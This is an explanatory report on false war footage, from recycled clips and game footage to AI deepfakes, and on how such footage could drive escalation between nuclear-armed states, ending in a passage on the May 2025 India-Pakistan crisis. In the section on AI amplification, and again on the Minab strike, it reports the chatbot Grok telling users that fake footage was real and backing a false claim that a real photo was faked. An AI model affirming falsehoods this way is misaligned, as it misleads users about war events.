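# False war footage and escalation risk between nuclear-armed states

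## What false crisis footage is and how nuclear crises escalate

False footage is any video or image that someone presents as evidence of a military event it does not show. Such footage, including old clips, video game scenes and AI-generated images, circulated during the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025, Russia's war in Ukraine and the wars with Iran in 2025 and 2026. In October 2026, for example, social media users claimed that a video of a large fire showed a "major strike" on an oil facility in Israel. The fire was at a market in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in August 2020, according to *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel* (2026) by Full Fact, a British charity that had already written about the clip twice.

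Footage of a market fire with the wrong caption is often harmless, but it may matter more in a nuclear crisis, a confrontation in which at least one party has nuclear weapons and they could conceivably be used. Does such footage make escalation more likely, and how do leaders check what they see before they act on it?

### Kinds of false footage

Footage is false when it does not come from the event it is said to show, even if that event took place. Attacks on Riyadh's main airport destroyed a Saudia airliner on 8 October 2026, but the video of a missile blowing the plane apart was fake, according to *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories.

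Misattributed footage is real or video-game footage presented with a false date, place or subject. Recycling an old clip takes only as long as writing a caption. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a frame, usually exposes the reuse. *On the digital frontlines of the Iran-Israel war* (2025), by Eurovision News Spotlight, a verification network of European broadcasters, describes a TikTok video that supposedly showed a record Iranian attack on Israel on 17 June 2025. Journalists ran a reverse image search on it and found that the footage was from Baghdad in 2003.

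Relabelling a recent clip is just as easy and can be harder to catch, since there may be no years-old copy to find. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes a case from March 2026, when high-profile accounts shared a video of a car accident in Riyadh and claimed it showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy there. To check a clip like that, someone has to work out where and when it was filmed by matching signs and buildings against maps and satellite images. Journalists and analysts who use public material to check events in this way are called open-source investigators.

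People can make false war footage for the price of a video game. Arma Reforger, one of a series of realistic military simulators, sold for $29.99 when Video Games Chronicle published *Arma 3 studio says game footage is being used*. PC Gamer's *Bohemia Interactive wants people to please stop using Arma 3* reports that players of Arma 3, another game in the series, can download Russian and Ukrainian equipment for free. It also reports a warning from the studio behind both games that fakers blur the picture to hide its origin. Very low resolution is therefore a clue, because even old phones film in high definition. Viewers who know the game are often the first to recognize the footage. TechBriefly's *U.S.-Iran conflict sees record-breaking deepfake content* (2026) reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott reposted a clip from the game War Thunder in 2026 and deleted it after X users attached a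 correction.

Edited footage starts from a genuine picture and changes part of it. The practice is old: Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for Switzerland's defence procurement agency, reproduces a First World War photograph of Australian soldiers with a doctored sky. AI tools have made it quick. In March 2026 the Tehran Times, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, shared a satellite image of heavy damage to a US Navy base in Bahrain. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found what appeared to be the genuine image underneath, taken in February 2025. Three parked vehicles stood in exactly the same spots in both. Finding the original and comparing the two is the usual way to expose an edit. (Iran really had struck the base, which made the fake more plausible.)

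AI-generated footage is video or images made wholly or largely by a generative model. A deepfake is AI-generated footage that imitates a real person. Such footage has become much cheaper and faster to make. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) described a system that needed a 15-to-20-minute recording, several hours of training and a computing cluster costing up to $10,000. In March 2026, Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, told BBC Verify that AI tools could do in minutes what used to require professional video production.

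Fact-checkers have caught such clips by visible watermarks, physical mistakes and the absence of any matching footage. Full Fact's *AI-generated video shared with claims it shows Iran attack on US airbase* describes a video with all three signs. It carried the watermark of OpenAI's Sora video generator, the smoke was strangely well lit, no shockwave followed the explosions, and genuine videos of the attack showed nothing like it. Length was another clue in 2025, when many AI clips ran for eight seconds or less because of a limit in Google's Veo 3 generator (PolitiFact, 2025). These clues become less useful as the generators improve. Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify told CNN (2026) that AI-generated content was becoming "extremely difficult to detect".

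AI can produce the exact scene a faker wants, but it has no price advantage over an old clip, which is free. Meier points out that a text prompt lets people fit the image to the message without reusing old pictures. A reverse image search therefore finds no earlier copy of a new AI clip, though this changes once the clip has been online for a while. The AI-generated video in Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) had been online for months before users presented it as an attack on 3 November 2026. A provenance record, which is signed data attached to a file that states its origin and edits, could help against every kind of false footage, but only where the file carries one.

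### AI generation and AI amplification

The phrase "AI fakes" covers two separate things. AI generation is the use of AI to make footage. AI amplification is the spread of false footage through automated accounts, ranking algorithms or chatbots, whether or not AI made the footage.

One widely shared video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv involved both generation and amplification. An AI model had generated it, and when X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it was real, Grok in many cases answered that it was, BBC Verify found. A ranking algorithm that pushed the 2003 Baghdad clip into a million feeds would only be amplifying it.

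Remedies for either AI-generated videos or old clips with new captions often fail to address the other. In March 2026 X announced that it would suspend creators from its payment scheme if they posted unlabeled AI-generated videos of armed conflict. A rule like that does not cover old clips with new captions, which can also earn money from views.

### How crises escalate

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds are subjective, one side can cross one without knowing that the other considers it significant.

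Deliberate escalation is an increase in violence that a leader chooses, knowing that others will see it as escalation. For example, after weeks of border skirmishes, a government might bomb the enemy's capital to force a ceasefire on its own terms. Inadvertent escalation results from misreading events or the other side, and nobody intends it as escalation. For example, a government might shell a town in reply to a bombardment that it saw on video but that never happened. RAND uses "inadvertent" more narrowly, for an act that the attacker does not regard as escalatory but the enemy does, and it classes operators' mistakes, such as bombing the wrong target, separately as accidents. Shelling the town fits even this narrower definition, because the government thinks it is retaliating in kind, while the other side, which fired nothing, sees an unprovoked attack.

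False footage can also serve as a pretext for deliberate escalation. Byman and colleagues recall that in 1939 SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany, to justify the invasion of Poland. A leader who uses such a pretext knows it is false, so better checking would not prevent the escalation. False footage could therefore raise the risk of war even if every government verified it perfectly.

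The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from low-level crisis to all-out war. A fake video would sit near the bottom. *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, disputes this model, arguing that disinformation and other pressure short of open fighting can move states suddenly to the strategic level, skipping the rungs in between. This is a claim about what could happen, and its value depends on the specific ways footage could affect decisions.

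Whether a nuclear crisis escalates depends heavily on the decision window, the time a leader has between a report and the last moment at which a response is useful. For example, a president who hears that missiles are in the air has at most until they land. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high operational alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

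Public fact-checking can take days. Lead Stories was fast, publishing its check of the carrier video on the day of the supposed attack. Users linked a video of red lights in the sky to an incident at a US air base in Suffolk on 13 November 2026, and Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) came out five days later. Checks at either speed could help in a crisis that lasts a week, but they would be of little use after a missile warning, when a leader has to rely on faster verification channels. A verification channel is any way for a decision-maker to test a report, such as a call to a commander, a sensor, a hotline or an outside analyst.

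Once fakes are common, people can also gain an advantage by dismissing real evidence as fake, which is called the liar's dividend. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, social media users falsely accused Spain's public broadcaster and other outlets of publishing a fake photograph of the destruction. Eurovision News Spotlight reported that Grok's answers supported the accusation for hours. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, attribute the strike to the United States and argue that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented reality with lasting doubt. In a nuclear crisis, people could likewise doubt real footage of missile launchers leaving their base, or a leader's sincere offer to stand down.

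### What a clip can claim

Most false footage supposedly shows a battlefield success or loss. The carrier video is one example. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video From 'SUETA' Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) covers another, an AI-generated video of damage that users shared as the result of a Ukrainian drone attack on the bridge between Russia and Crimea.

Other clips supposedly show forces on the move. During the war of June 2025, a rumour spread that Pakistan had sent 750 ballistic missiles to Iran. Videos shared as evidence showed AI-generated trucks with no drivers and people who vanished mid-motion, according to *The first AI war* by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a fact-checking and research network.

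The rarest and most serious claim is that a nuclear event has occurred: a launch, a radiation leak, or a leader's announcement that weapons are ready or in use. The best-known wartime deepfake also showed a leader making an announcement, though not about nuclear weapons. In it, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell Ukrainians to lay down their arms. His office disowned it immediately.

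Battlefield claims are the most common, but the other two kinds, missile movements and launches, matter more for nuclear risk because they are harder for a government to check for itself and leave it less time to wait. The US Navy knows whether its carrier is afloat. A false report of its loss may enrage the public and put real pressure on the government, but the commander-in-chief can settle the fact with a call, and the sinking, if it happened, is already over. A government can't settle a report of a missile convoy on the enemy's side of the border by calling its own forces, and waiting is risky because the convoy bears on what the enemy will do next. Waiting is riskiest with a supposed launch, which also leaves the least time to decide.

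The categories can overlap. India's strikes in May 2025 hit Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Changing the caption on a clip of an explosion at such a base turns a battlefield claim into a claim about a nuclear leak.

### Which parties have nuclear weapons

SIPRI (2026) counts all three conflicts among the six wars between states in 2025, up from three in 2024. Only one of them, between India and Pakistan, set nuclear-armed states directly against each other. SIPRI estimates that India has about 190 warheads and Pakistan about 170 (National Herald, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI*, 2026).

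Kristensen and Korda estimate that Russia has a military stockpile of perhaps 4,400 nuclear warheads, while Ukraine has none. SIPRI also lists North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, as a party to the war in Ukraine on Russia's side. The war risks a clash between nuclear powers mainly because Ukraine's backers include the nuclear-armed United States, Britain and France.

In the wars with Iran, the United States and Israel have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not publicly acknowledge its own. Iran has none. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. Because the International Atomic Energy Agency has been unable to verify that stockpile since June 2025, a false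 clip about an Iranian bomb would be harder to refute than one about a sunken ship.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how false footage might change a decision, and when that would require a leader to believe it, but not how often this happens. Case reports show what circulated, who shared it and what governments did next. They are weak evidence of the footage's effect, because a crisis that ended peacefully might have done so despite the footage or without any leader having seen it. Fact-checkers also choose clips that are popular and possible to check, so their cases are not a representative sample.

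Counts of posts correct some of that by measuring how much false footage there was, how many views it got and what share of it was made with AI. But they don't show whether viewers believed the footage, and views among the public are little evidence of what the few people who can order a strike believed.

Experiments are the best evidence on cause because researchers can show a false clip to some participants and not to others, then compare their decisions. However, the participants know that no city is at stake. Records of leaders' conduct are weaker evidence on cause, but they cover decisions with real stakes, and the papers or memoirs may show what a leader believed and how the leader checked it. Such records are scarce, and much of the recent material is secret.

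Understanding how verification channels work mostly helps answer the second question. Whether a leader could have checked a report before having to decide depends on which sensors, hotlines and analysts the government has and how fast they respond. Only the record of past crises can show whether a frightened leader would wait for the answer.

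## Theories of how false footage could cause or prevent escalation

False footage could lead to escalation in four main ways. A leader might believe it, a flood of it might slow the analysts who advise the leader, public anger might make restraint too politically damaging, or the enemy might misread a government's reaction to it. Each pathway has several steps, and all of them must happen for it to lead to escalation. If a pathway has five steps and each has a 50% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that all five happen is about 3%.

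A war produces thousands of false clips, so even a 3 percent risk per clip matters, but the risks aren't independent because the same leader, advisers and sensors are the final check on every clip. If they are good at catching fakes, they will catch nearly all of them, but if they have a blind spot, many clips could get through.

### A leader believes the fake

False footage could cause escalation most directly if a leader saw it and acted on it. In the Foreign Affairs article *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025), a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Donald Trump and many of his close advisers sometimes repost deepfakes on social media. A US president can legally order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone. An American land-based missile can reach its target within half an hour, and nobody can recall it after launch. Dumbacher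 concludes that misinformation could be disastrous if it deceived a president for even a few minutes.

Dumbacher's examples are hypothetical. In the most extreme, a deepfake convinces a leader that an enemy's first strike is under way. In others, an American leader who has watched a deepfake mistakes Russian missile tests for the start of an attack, or Chinese live-fire exercises for an attack on US allies. The tests and exercises are real, and the deepfake only changes how the leader interprets them. Misleading a leader this way is probably easier than inventing an attack, since the leader's own intelligence would confirm that missiles are flying or guns are firing.

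For a leader's mistake to cause escalation, the footage must reach the leader before a correction does, and the leader must believe it. The supposed event must seem to call for force. The leader must also prefer acting to waiting, and nobody with better information must be able to reach the leader before the time to decide runs out. Claims about a government's own forces usually fail because the leader can check them with a call, as Trump did about an American aircraft carrier.

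Sole authority makes this pathway more dangerous, but advisers who can't veto a president's order can still tell the president that the video is fake.

### Launch warnings and reports of movement

How much a video can matter depends on how fast a leader has to respond. The United States and Russia both keep forces ready to "launch on warning", which means firing after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Leaders would have only minutes to decide, and their main evidence would come from satellites and radars. A video of the launch could affect the decision only if someone filmed it, posted it and brought it to officials' attention within those minutes. If the video were fake, the sensors would not detect a matching launch. A fake launch video is therefore unlikely to start a nuclear war by itself.

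False footage could make a sensor error worse. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false. According to Dumbacher, American officials verifying an alarm today might check satellite data on known military sites, foreign leaders' recent statements, and accounts from the ground on social media. An officer in Petrov's position who looked online and found a convincing fake clip of missiles leaving their silos might well report the alarm as real.

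This scenario would require a malfunction and a fake video within the same few minutes. The two are very unlikely to occur together unless fake launch videos are already circulating throughout the crisis or one attacker causes both. Under current US policy, the president can also wait until a warhead has struck before responding. Dumbacher favours giving intelligence professionals time to validate the information, arguing that "accuracy should take precedence over speed" because the United States could still retaliate after a first strike.

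Public footage could have much more influence on the response to reports that troops or missile launchers are on the move, because leaders have hours or days to decide. The opposing government may have no sensor watching the right road at the right time, and a passer-by with a phone might be the first to see a convoy. Governments also usually respond to such reports with steps short of a nuclear launch, such as raising alert levels or dispersing aircraft, so they may be willing to act on weaker evidence.

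Such reports also become more alarming as people pass them on. The Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, traced how a news headline about a large-scale Chinese military aircraft presence near Taiwan spread. Financial news accounts shared the headline alone, which readers could easily take to mean that China was preparing a military build-up. Accounts that aggregate open-source intelligence then rewrote it in capital letters as a massive Chinese presence surrounding the island, and their posts drew tens of thousands of likes and reposts. Taiwan's military tracks the aircraft itself, so it was in no danger of being fooled, but a more distant government with fewer sensors in the area would have had more reason to worry.

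If a clip takes six hours to reach a minister, analysts also have six hours to find out where it was filmed. False footage of military movements is most dangerous where checking is slow, for example under heavy cloud or deep inside the other side's territory.

### Analysts are overloaded

False footage could also do harm without convincing anyone. Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford University, makes this argument in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in March 2026. Lin starts from the premise that deception has become easier. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce enormous volumes of text and, increasingly, images and video. They also take little expertise to use, so more people can now corrupt public information.

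Analysts who spend time checking false footage have less time for real warnings, and their deadline for advising the leader stays the same. In an extract that the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted as *AI-enabled corruption of the information environment*, Lin describes "plausible but false leads that analysts must treat as potentially meaningful". Lin's central claim, quoted in Drollette's *Introduction* (2026) to the magazine issue that carried Lin's article, is that AI brings "a significant possibility of elevating nuclear escalation risks". It would do so by amplifying disinformation, overloading analysts, shortening the time for decisions and exploiting the weaknesses of the people and institutions that control nuclear weapons.

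Lin illustrates the claim with three hypothetical scenarios, one about Taiwan, one about a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and one about a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Drollette summarizes AI's role in them as a "threat multiplier" that shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals nuclear-armed states use to show each other their intentions. Lin's argument therefore goes beyond the overloading of analysts and covers parts of all four pathways.

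Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war, even if nobody intends harm, by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation spirals and overwhelming decision-makers with information.

For overload to cause escalation, the fakes have to reach the analysts who brief leaders and be good enough that the analysts can't dismiss them at a glance. Sorting them has to delay the assessment or crowd out something important. The leader then has to choose force without having the assessment. A leader who lacks good information could just as easily do nothing, and in many crises a slower decision would be safer. Overload is dangerous mainly when the leader thinks that waiting would mean losing, for example because the enemy might destroy the country's missiles on the ground.

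The supply of fakes is the best-supported part of the chain from false footage to escalation. Brookings reports that observers of the 2026 war with Iran stressed the unprecedented volume of AI-generated content. A US Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*).

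The later links are much less certain. Lin writes that synthetic content shapes early assessments and crisis briefings, "often with more impact than traditional intelligence". Establishing this would take records of real briefings, because hypothetical scenarios can't show what happens inside governments. Analysts can also adapt by giving social media less attention, though they would then miss some real warnings.

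### An angry public narrows the choices

A leader who knows a video is false might still escalate if voters believe it and demand revenge. Better intelligence helps prevent this only if the government can also persuade the public that the video is false.

The usual example of false footage adding to pressure for escalation is India's 2019 crisis with Pakistan. On 14 February a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police officers in Kashmir. Indian social media filled with gory pictures, many of them from elsewhere. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), one video that supposedly showed the bombing was from Iraq and another was from Syria. Mainstream media republished some of the false images, which fuelled calls for retaliation in the middle of an election campaign. Less than two weeks after the bombing, Indian jets attacked what India called a terrorist camp inside Pakistan.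 Experts told the newspaper that fake news had helped bring the two countries close to another war.

It is hard to say how much the fakes added. For this pathway to work, a clip has to spread widely, be believed, and make people angrier than the true events already had. The leader then has to expect punishment for restraint and go further than he or she otherwise would have. In 2019 the true event was a bombing that killed 40 people. Defense One's *India’s and Pakistan’s Lies Thwarted a War* (2019) argues that India's leadership had to respond forcefully anyway, because it had responded to lesser attacks before and Prime Minister Narendra Modi faced an election within months. India might have bombed the same camp on the same night even without the Iraqi video.

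A cleaner test would be a crisis in which the real event was minor and only the fake was outrageous, such as a border scuffle that a video falsely shows as a massacre. In that case, a well-informed government would also have the strongest reason to correct the public, or to leave the error uncorrected if it wanted a war.

### The other side misreads the reaction

Suppose country A sees a false video of country B's missile launchers leaving their base and disperses its bombers as a precaution. B, whose launchers haven't moved, sees A's bombers dispersing for no apparent reason and concludes that A is preparing to attack. B then orders its launchers out of their base so that they will survive. A's satellites photograph the launchers on the road, which seems to confirm the false video.

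This example is a case of inadvertent escalation, because neither side wants a war and both think they are being careful. The escalation requires only a mild reaction to the fake video. A doesn't have to be sure the video is real, because dispersing bombers is a reasonable precaution even if the odds that it is real are fairly low.

For state A's reaction to a false video to provoke a military response from state B, the reaction has to be visible and B has to notice it. B also has to miss the connection to the video or refuse to believe that A fell for it. Finally, B has to see the reaction as preparation for an attack and respond with its own forces instead of asking A for an explanation. If the video is public, B's officials can watch it too and have a good chance of guessing why A reacted. But that might not reassure them, because they know the video is false and may suspect that A knows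 too and is using it as a pretext.

A quick call between governments could clear up confusion over false footage, but Dumbacher notes that Washington has a crisis hotline to Moscow and none to Beijing. Signals are also hard to read when they have several audiences. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) studied five crises in South Asia from 2001 to 2025 and found that leaders' signals reassured some audiences as well as threatening others, as part of a broader crisis diplomacy than the two-sided nuclear brinkmanship of the Cold War. A prime minister may make a threat to satisfy voters at home, and a general across the border may interpret it quite differently.

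### What a video is worth when fakes are cheap

Easily made fakes don't simply make leaders easier to fool, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, a government is watching for an enemy to move its missile launchers. The chance that they move on any given night is 2%, and when they do, a video of them appears 80% of the time. If the government sees a video, how confident should it be that the launchers have moved?

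How strongly a video indicates that launchers have moved depends on how often false videos appear on nights when they haven't. In a hypothetical 1,000 nights, the launchers move on 20, and a video appears on 16 of those. Any video on the other 980 nights is false.

| | False video on 4% of quiet nights | False video on 40% of quiet nights |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a movement and a video | 16 | 16 |
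| Nights with no movement and a false video | about 39 | 392 |
| Chance that the launchers moved, given a video | about 29% | about 4% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If *f* is the share of quiet nights with a false video, the chance that the launchers have moved after a video appears is

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × *f*).

A single video raises the government's belief from 2% to 29% when fakes are rare, but only to about 4% when they are common. A careful viewer is therefore harder to fool when fakes are common, because each video is weaker evidence.

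The same arithmetic applies to true videos, because the government can't tell them from false ones just by looking. Suppose it puts its forces on alert whenever its belief reaches 25%. When fakes are rare, it catches 16 of the 20 real movements but also responds to 39 false alarms. When fakes are common, no video raises its belief to 25%, so it catches none of the real movements this way.

Common fakes also lower the confidence an analyst can reach by combining a video with other evidence. If a satellite report of launchers on the road is 50 times as likely when they have moved as when they haven't, the report and a video together bring the analyst's belief that they have moved to about 95% when fakes are rare, but only about 67% when fakes are common.

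The protection also depends on the viewer knowing that fakes have become common. A government that still assumed they were rare would go on alert on 408 nights out of 1,000, and on 392 of those nights nothing would have moved. The riskiest time may therefore be just after fakes become common, before officials have adjusted. Good checking can make videos useful as evidence again. If analysts could weed out nine fakes in ten without rejecting any true videos, there would again be a 29% chance that something had moved when a video passed the check.

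### How AI summaries could carry a fake inward

Military and diplomatic staffs can use AI tools to summarise what the public is reporting, and these tools could put a fake into an official briefing. Suppose that forty accounts post the same false clip of a launcher convoy overnight. The tool drops the account names and the blurry picture, which might have made a human viewer suspicious, and turns the posts into a line about "multiple reports" of launchers on the move. An officer pastes the line into the morning briefing, and the leader takes it to be the staff's own work. The phrase "multiple reports" can make one clip seem like several independent sightings. At the rare-fakes odds in the example above, someone who counted two copies of one clip as two independent sightings would raise their belief from 2% to 89% instead of 29%. People may not catch the mistake, because those with average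 familiarity with AI tend to defer to its outputs instead of checking them, according to research cited by Dumbacher. SIPRI (2025) also warns that opaque recommendations from an AI decision-support system can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

Something like the second half of this chain has already happened. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to CNN reporting relayed in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The case is evidence that AI-written text from one analyst can lead to preparations for the use of force between two nuclear powers. The problem did not involve false footage, so the case is not evidence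 that a fake video would get into such a report.

Labelling machine-generated content in intelligence reports would help only partly. Dumbacher writes that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, discloses when its reports contain such content. A reader learns that a machine wrote the summary, but not whether any of the videos it was based on were false.

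### Why leaders may be hard to fool

Some scholars think people overrate disinformation in general. In *Disinformation in International Politics*, Lanoszka (2019) argues that international disinformation campaigns fail at what he takes to be their ultimate aim, which is to change what states do about alliances and armaments. He argues that a campaign has to get past three obstacles.

One reason false footage may have little effect is that states distrust each other. No world government punishes states for lying, so they discount what their adversaries tell them. Lanoszka also reviews a rationalist theory in which states should believe only signals that are costly to send. By that standard, states should give very little weight to a video that anyone can make for free, as the launcher example also suggests.

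But distrust protects better against false reassurance than against false alarms. Lanoszka himself notes that governments tend to expect the worst from an enemy. Such a government would dismiss a fake video of the enemy's troops going home, but might readily accept one of those troops advancing. It also may not know that the enemy posted the clip, since the enemy can do so anonymously.

The next obstacle Lanoszka describes for a forger is what people already believe. Leaders have secret intelligence and also rely on experience and rules of thumb. Ordinary citizens judge foreign news according to their party and ideology.

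This protects a leader who expects peace. The leader in the launcher example thought a movement was only 2% likely, so a video barely mattered when fakes were common. In a severe crisis, the same leader might start at 20%, and the same video would raise that to 33%. Secret intelligence is the stronger protection of the two, if it covers the right place and arrives in time. But leaders don't always use it well, and Lanoszka accepts that they often make mistakes in processing information.

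Governments can also respond by correcting falsehoods quickly and keeping people from repeating them. Lanoszka thinks this can work even in a polarized country, because people dismiss a false story as foreign meddling if it serves the adversary too obviously, and a story that is too subtle only repeats what some of them already thought. In 2019, the day after the bombing, India's paramilitary police set up a fact-checking team of 12, which asked the force's 300,000 members to report misleading posts. The team debunked about 20 stories in the following days, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such work is useful but much too slow to inform a decision that a leader has to make in an hour.

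Lanoszka tests the theory on Russia's campaign against the Baltic states since 2014, which he chose because disinformation seemed most likely to succeed there. He finds that the campaign had little impact. This is evidence against the more dramatic claims about disinformation, but it concerns policies that take years to make. A government has far more time to notice a mistake when negotiating an alliance than when deciding whether to disperse its bombers. The Baltic case is therefore better evidence about campaigns to shift public opinion than about a single clip that deceives a leader for an hour.

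In *Disinformation in International Relations*, Gerrits also warns against overstating disinformation's effect on security, because it exploits existing divisions and concerns more than it creates them. This is less reassuring in a crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals than in peacetime, because a forger would have plenty of hostility and fear to exploit.

### How confusion can let both sides stop

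False claims may help to end a crisis. After India and Pakistan fought in 2019, most people in each country seemed to believe their own government's version of events. Sadanand Dhume, a South Asia specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that this created room for de-escalation, because "both sides can declare victory to their people and go home".

The Indian and Pakistani accounts were very different. Indian media, citing government leaks, reported that the airstrike had destroyed the camp and killed some 300 terrorists. Pakistan said it had driven the jets off and their bombs had fallen on forest. India said its pilot had shot down a Pakistani F-16 before being captured. Defense One reports that analysts who studied commercial satellite images found little evidence of widespread damage at the camp and no sign of the F-16. Some social media users shared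 images from a video game as proof of India's claims. Both publics could celebrate, Indians over a successful raid and Pakistanis over the capture of the pilot, whom Pakistan sent home on 1 March.

Defense One finds the same pattern in 1999, when Pakistani soldiers seized mountain posts in Kargil, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India kept describing them in public as militants well after it knew who they were. That limited outrage in India and gave Pakistan's prime minister an honourable way out. One speaker in the Stimson Center's *Disinformation and Crisis Escalation in South Asia* (2022) suggested that India may need some disinformation to satisfy domestic outrage.

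In both crises, though, the most important falsehoods were official statements. Video game clips may have made India's story more vivid, but India would have told it without them. The argument also assumes that both governments want to stop and that each public trusts its own side. Censorship can help maintain that trust, and in May 2025 both countries blocked accounts or channels from the other side, according to South Asian Voices. But deepfakes from the same conflict showed each country's prime minister admitting defeat, and a leader whose public believed such a video would find it harder to claim victory and stop.

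The effect of false footage also depends on when it spreads. False images shared before India's airstrike in 2019 added to the demand for retaliation, and false claims shared afterward helped to satisfy it. Fakes might therefore make an initial attack more likely and a second one less likely in the same crisis.

Exaggerated claims of victory may raise the risk of escalation in a later crisis. Defense One warns that people with an exaggerated idea of their military's success will expect more of it next time, and that a government may feel compelled to meet those expectations. The Stimson Center notes that India's and Pakistan's claims of victory in 2019 imply that the two countries learned different lessons. India's lesson was that there is room for limited force without nuclear escalation, and that it could no longer stay passive. India struck Pakistan again in May 2025. The Stimson Center's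 *Four Days in May* reports that after four days of fighting, both sides again declared victory amid considerable misinformation.

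## Case reports from India and Pakistan, May 2025

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 are a good test of these theories because two nuclear-armed governments were choosing targets while false footage spread in both countries. If false footage can push leaders to escalate, this conflict might show some evidence of it. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls the fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since the Kargil War of 1999.

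### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the gunmen. Pakistan denied this and called the attack a false flag operation, claiming that India had staged it as a pretext. The table below lists the main events in Indian time. It draws on chronologies from the Stimson Center and from *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty 2026), a study for the British think tank BASIC.

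| Date | Fighting and diplomacy | Main false items |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam | |
| 23–24 April | India suspends a river-sharing treaty and expels diplomats; Pakistan closes its airspace to Indian aircraft and halts trade | |
| 1 May | Skirmishes continue along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir | A deepfake shows Donald Trump threatening to "erase Pakistan" |
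| 6–7 May | India strikes nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir; Pakistan says it shot down six Indian jets | Photos of old Indian crashes circulate as a newly downed Rafale fighter |
| 8 May | Pakistani drones attack overnight; India strikes air defence radars | A Pakistani government account posts a game clip; a deepfake shows Pakistan's military spokesman admitting losses; late that evening, users claim that India has destroyed Karachi port |
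| 9 May | Drone attacks continue; US Vice President JD Vance phones India's prime minister, Narendra Modi | The port's own X account reports heavy damage, then says it was hacked |
| 10 May | India strikes at least 11 military sites; Pakistan fires missiles and drones at Indian bases; a ceasefire takes effect at 5 p.m. | Pakistan's military spokesman says that Indian missiles have landed in India |
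| 13 May | The ceasefire is in its fourth day | A forged memo reports a radiation leak in Pakistan |

Most of the false items in the table appeared after India's first strikes, so they can't explain India's decision to attack. According to the Stimson Center, the debate after 22 April was about how and on what scale India would respond, not whether it would. False footage had more opportunity to affect events between 7 and 10 May, when each government had to decide how to answer the other's latest attack.

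### The destruction of Karachi port

At about 11 p.m. on 8 May, a Hindu nationalist account on X claimed that the whole port of Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, was in ashes. The post got two million views, according to *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a report by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation. Other users posted images as supposed evidence. One used footage from Philadelphia, where a medical jet had crashed in January, and that post got 2.9 million views.

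Indian television reported the attack as fact that night. *The fictional strikes on the Karachi port*, by the Indian fact-checking site Alt News, lists India Today, Aaj Tak, TV9 Bharatvarsh, ABP and Zee News among the channels that did so. Several played air raid sirens over their coverage, and India Today had a retired general comment on the navy's supposed attack. ABP Ananda, a Bengali channel, presented the Philadelphia clip as footage of damage done by the Indian aircraft carrier INS Vikrant. Other outlets used a photo of a different carrier at a 2023 naval drill.

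ISD found that at least ten Indian news channels reported the attack, and concludes that they relied on claims spreading on social media. Alt News says it is unclear whether the channels took their pictures from social media or social media users took them from the channels. This matters for prevention because removing posts from X would do little to stop a story that started in a newsroom.

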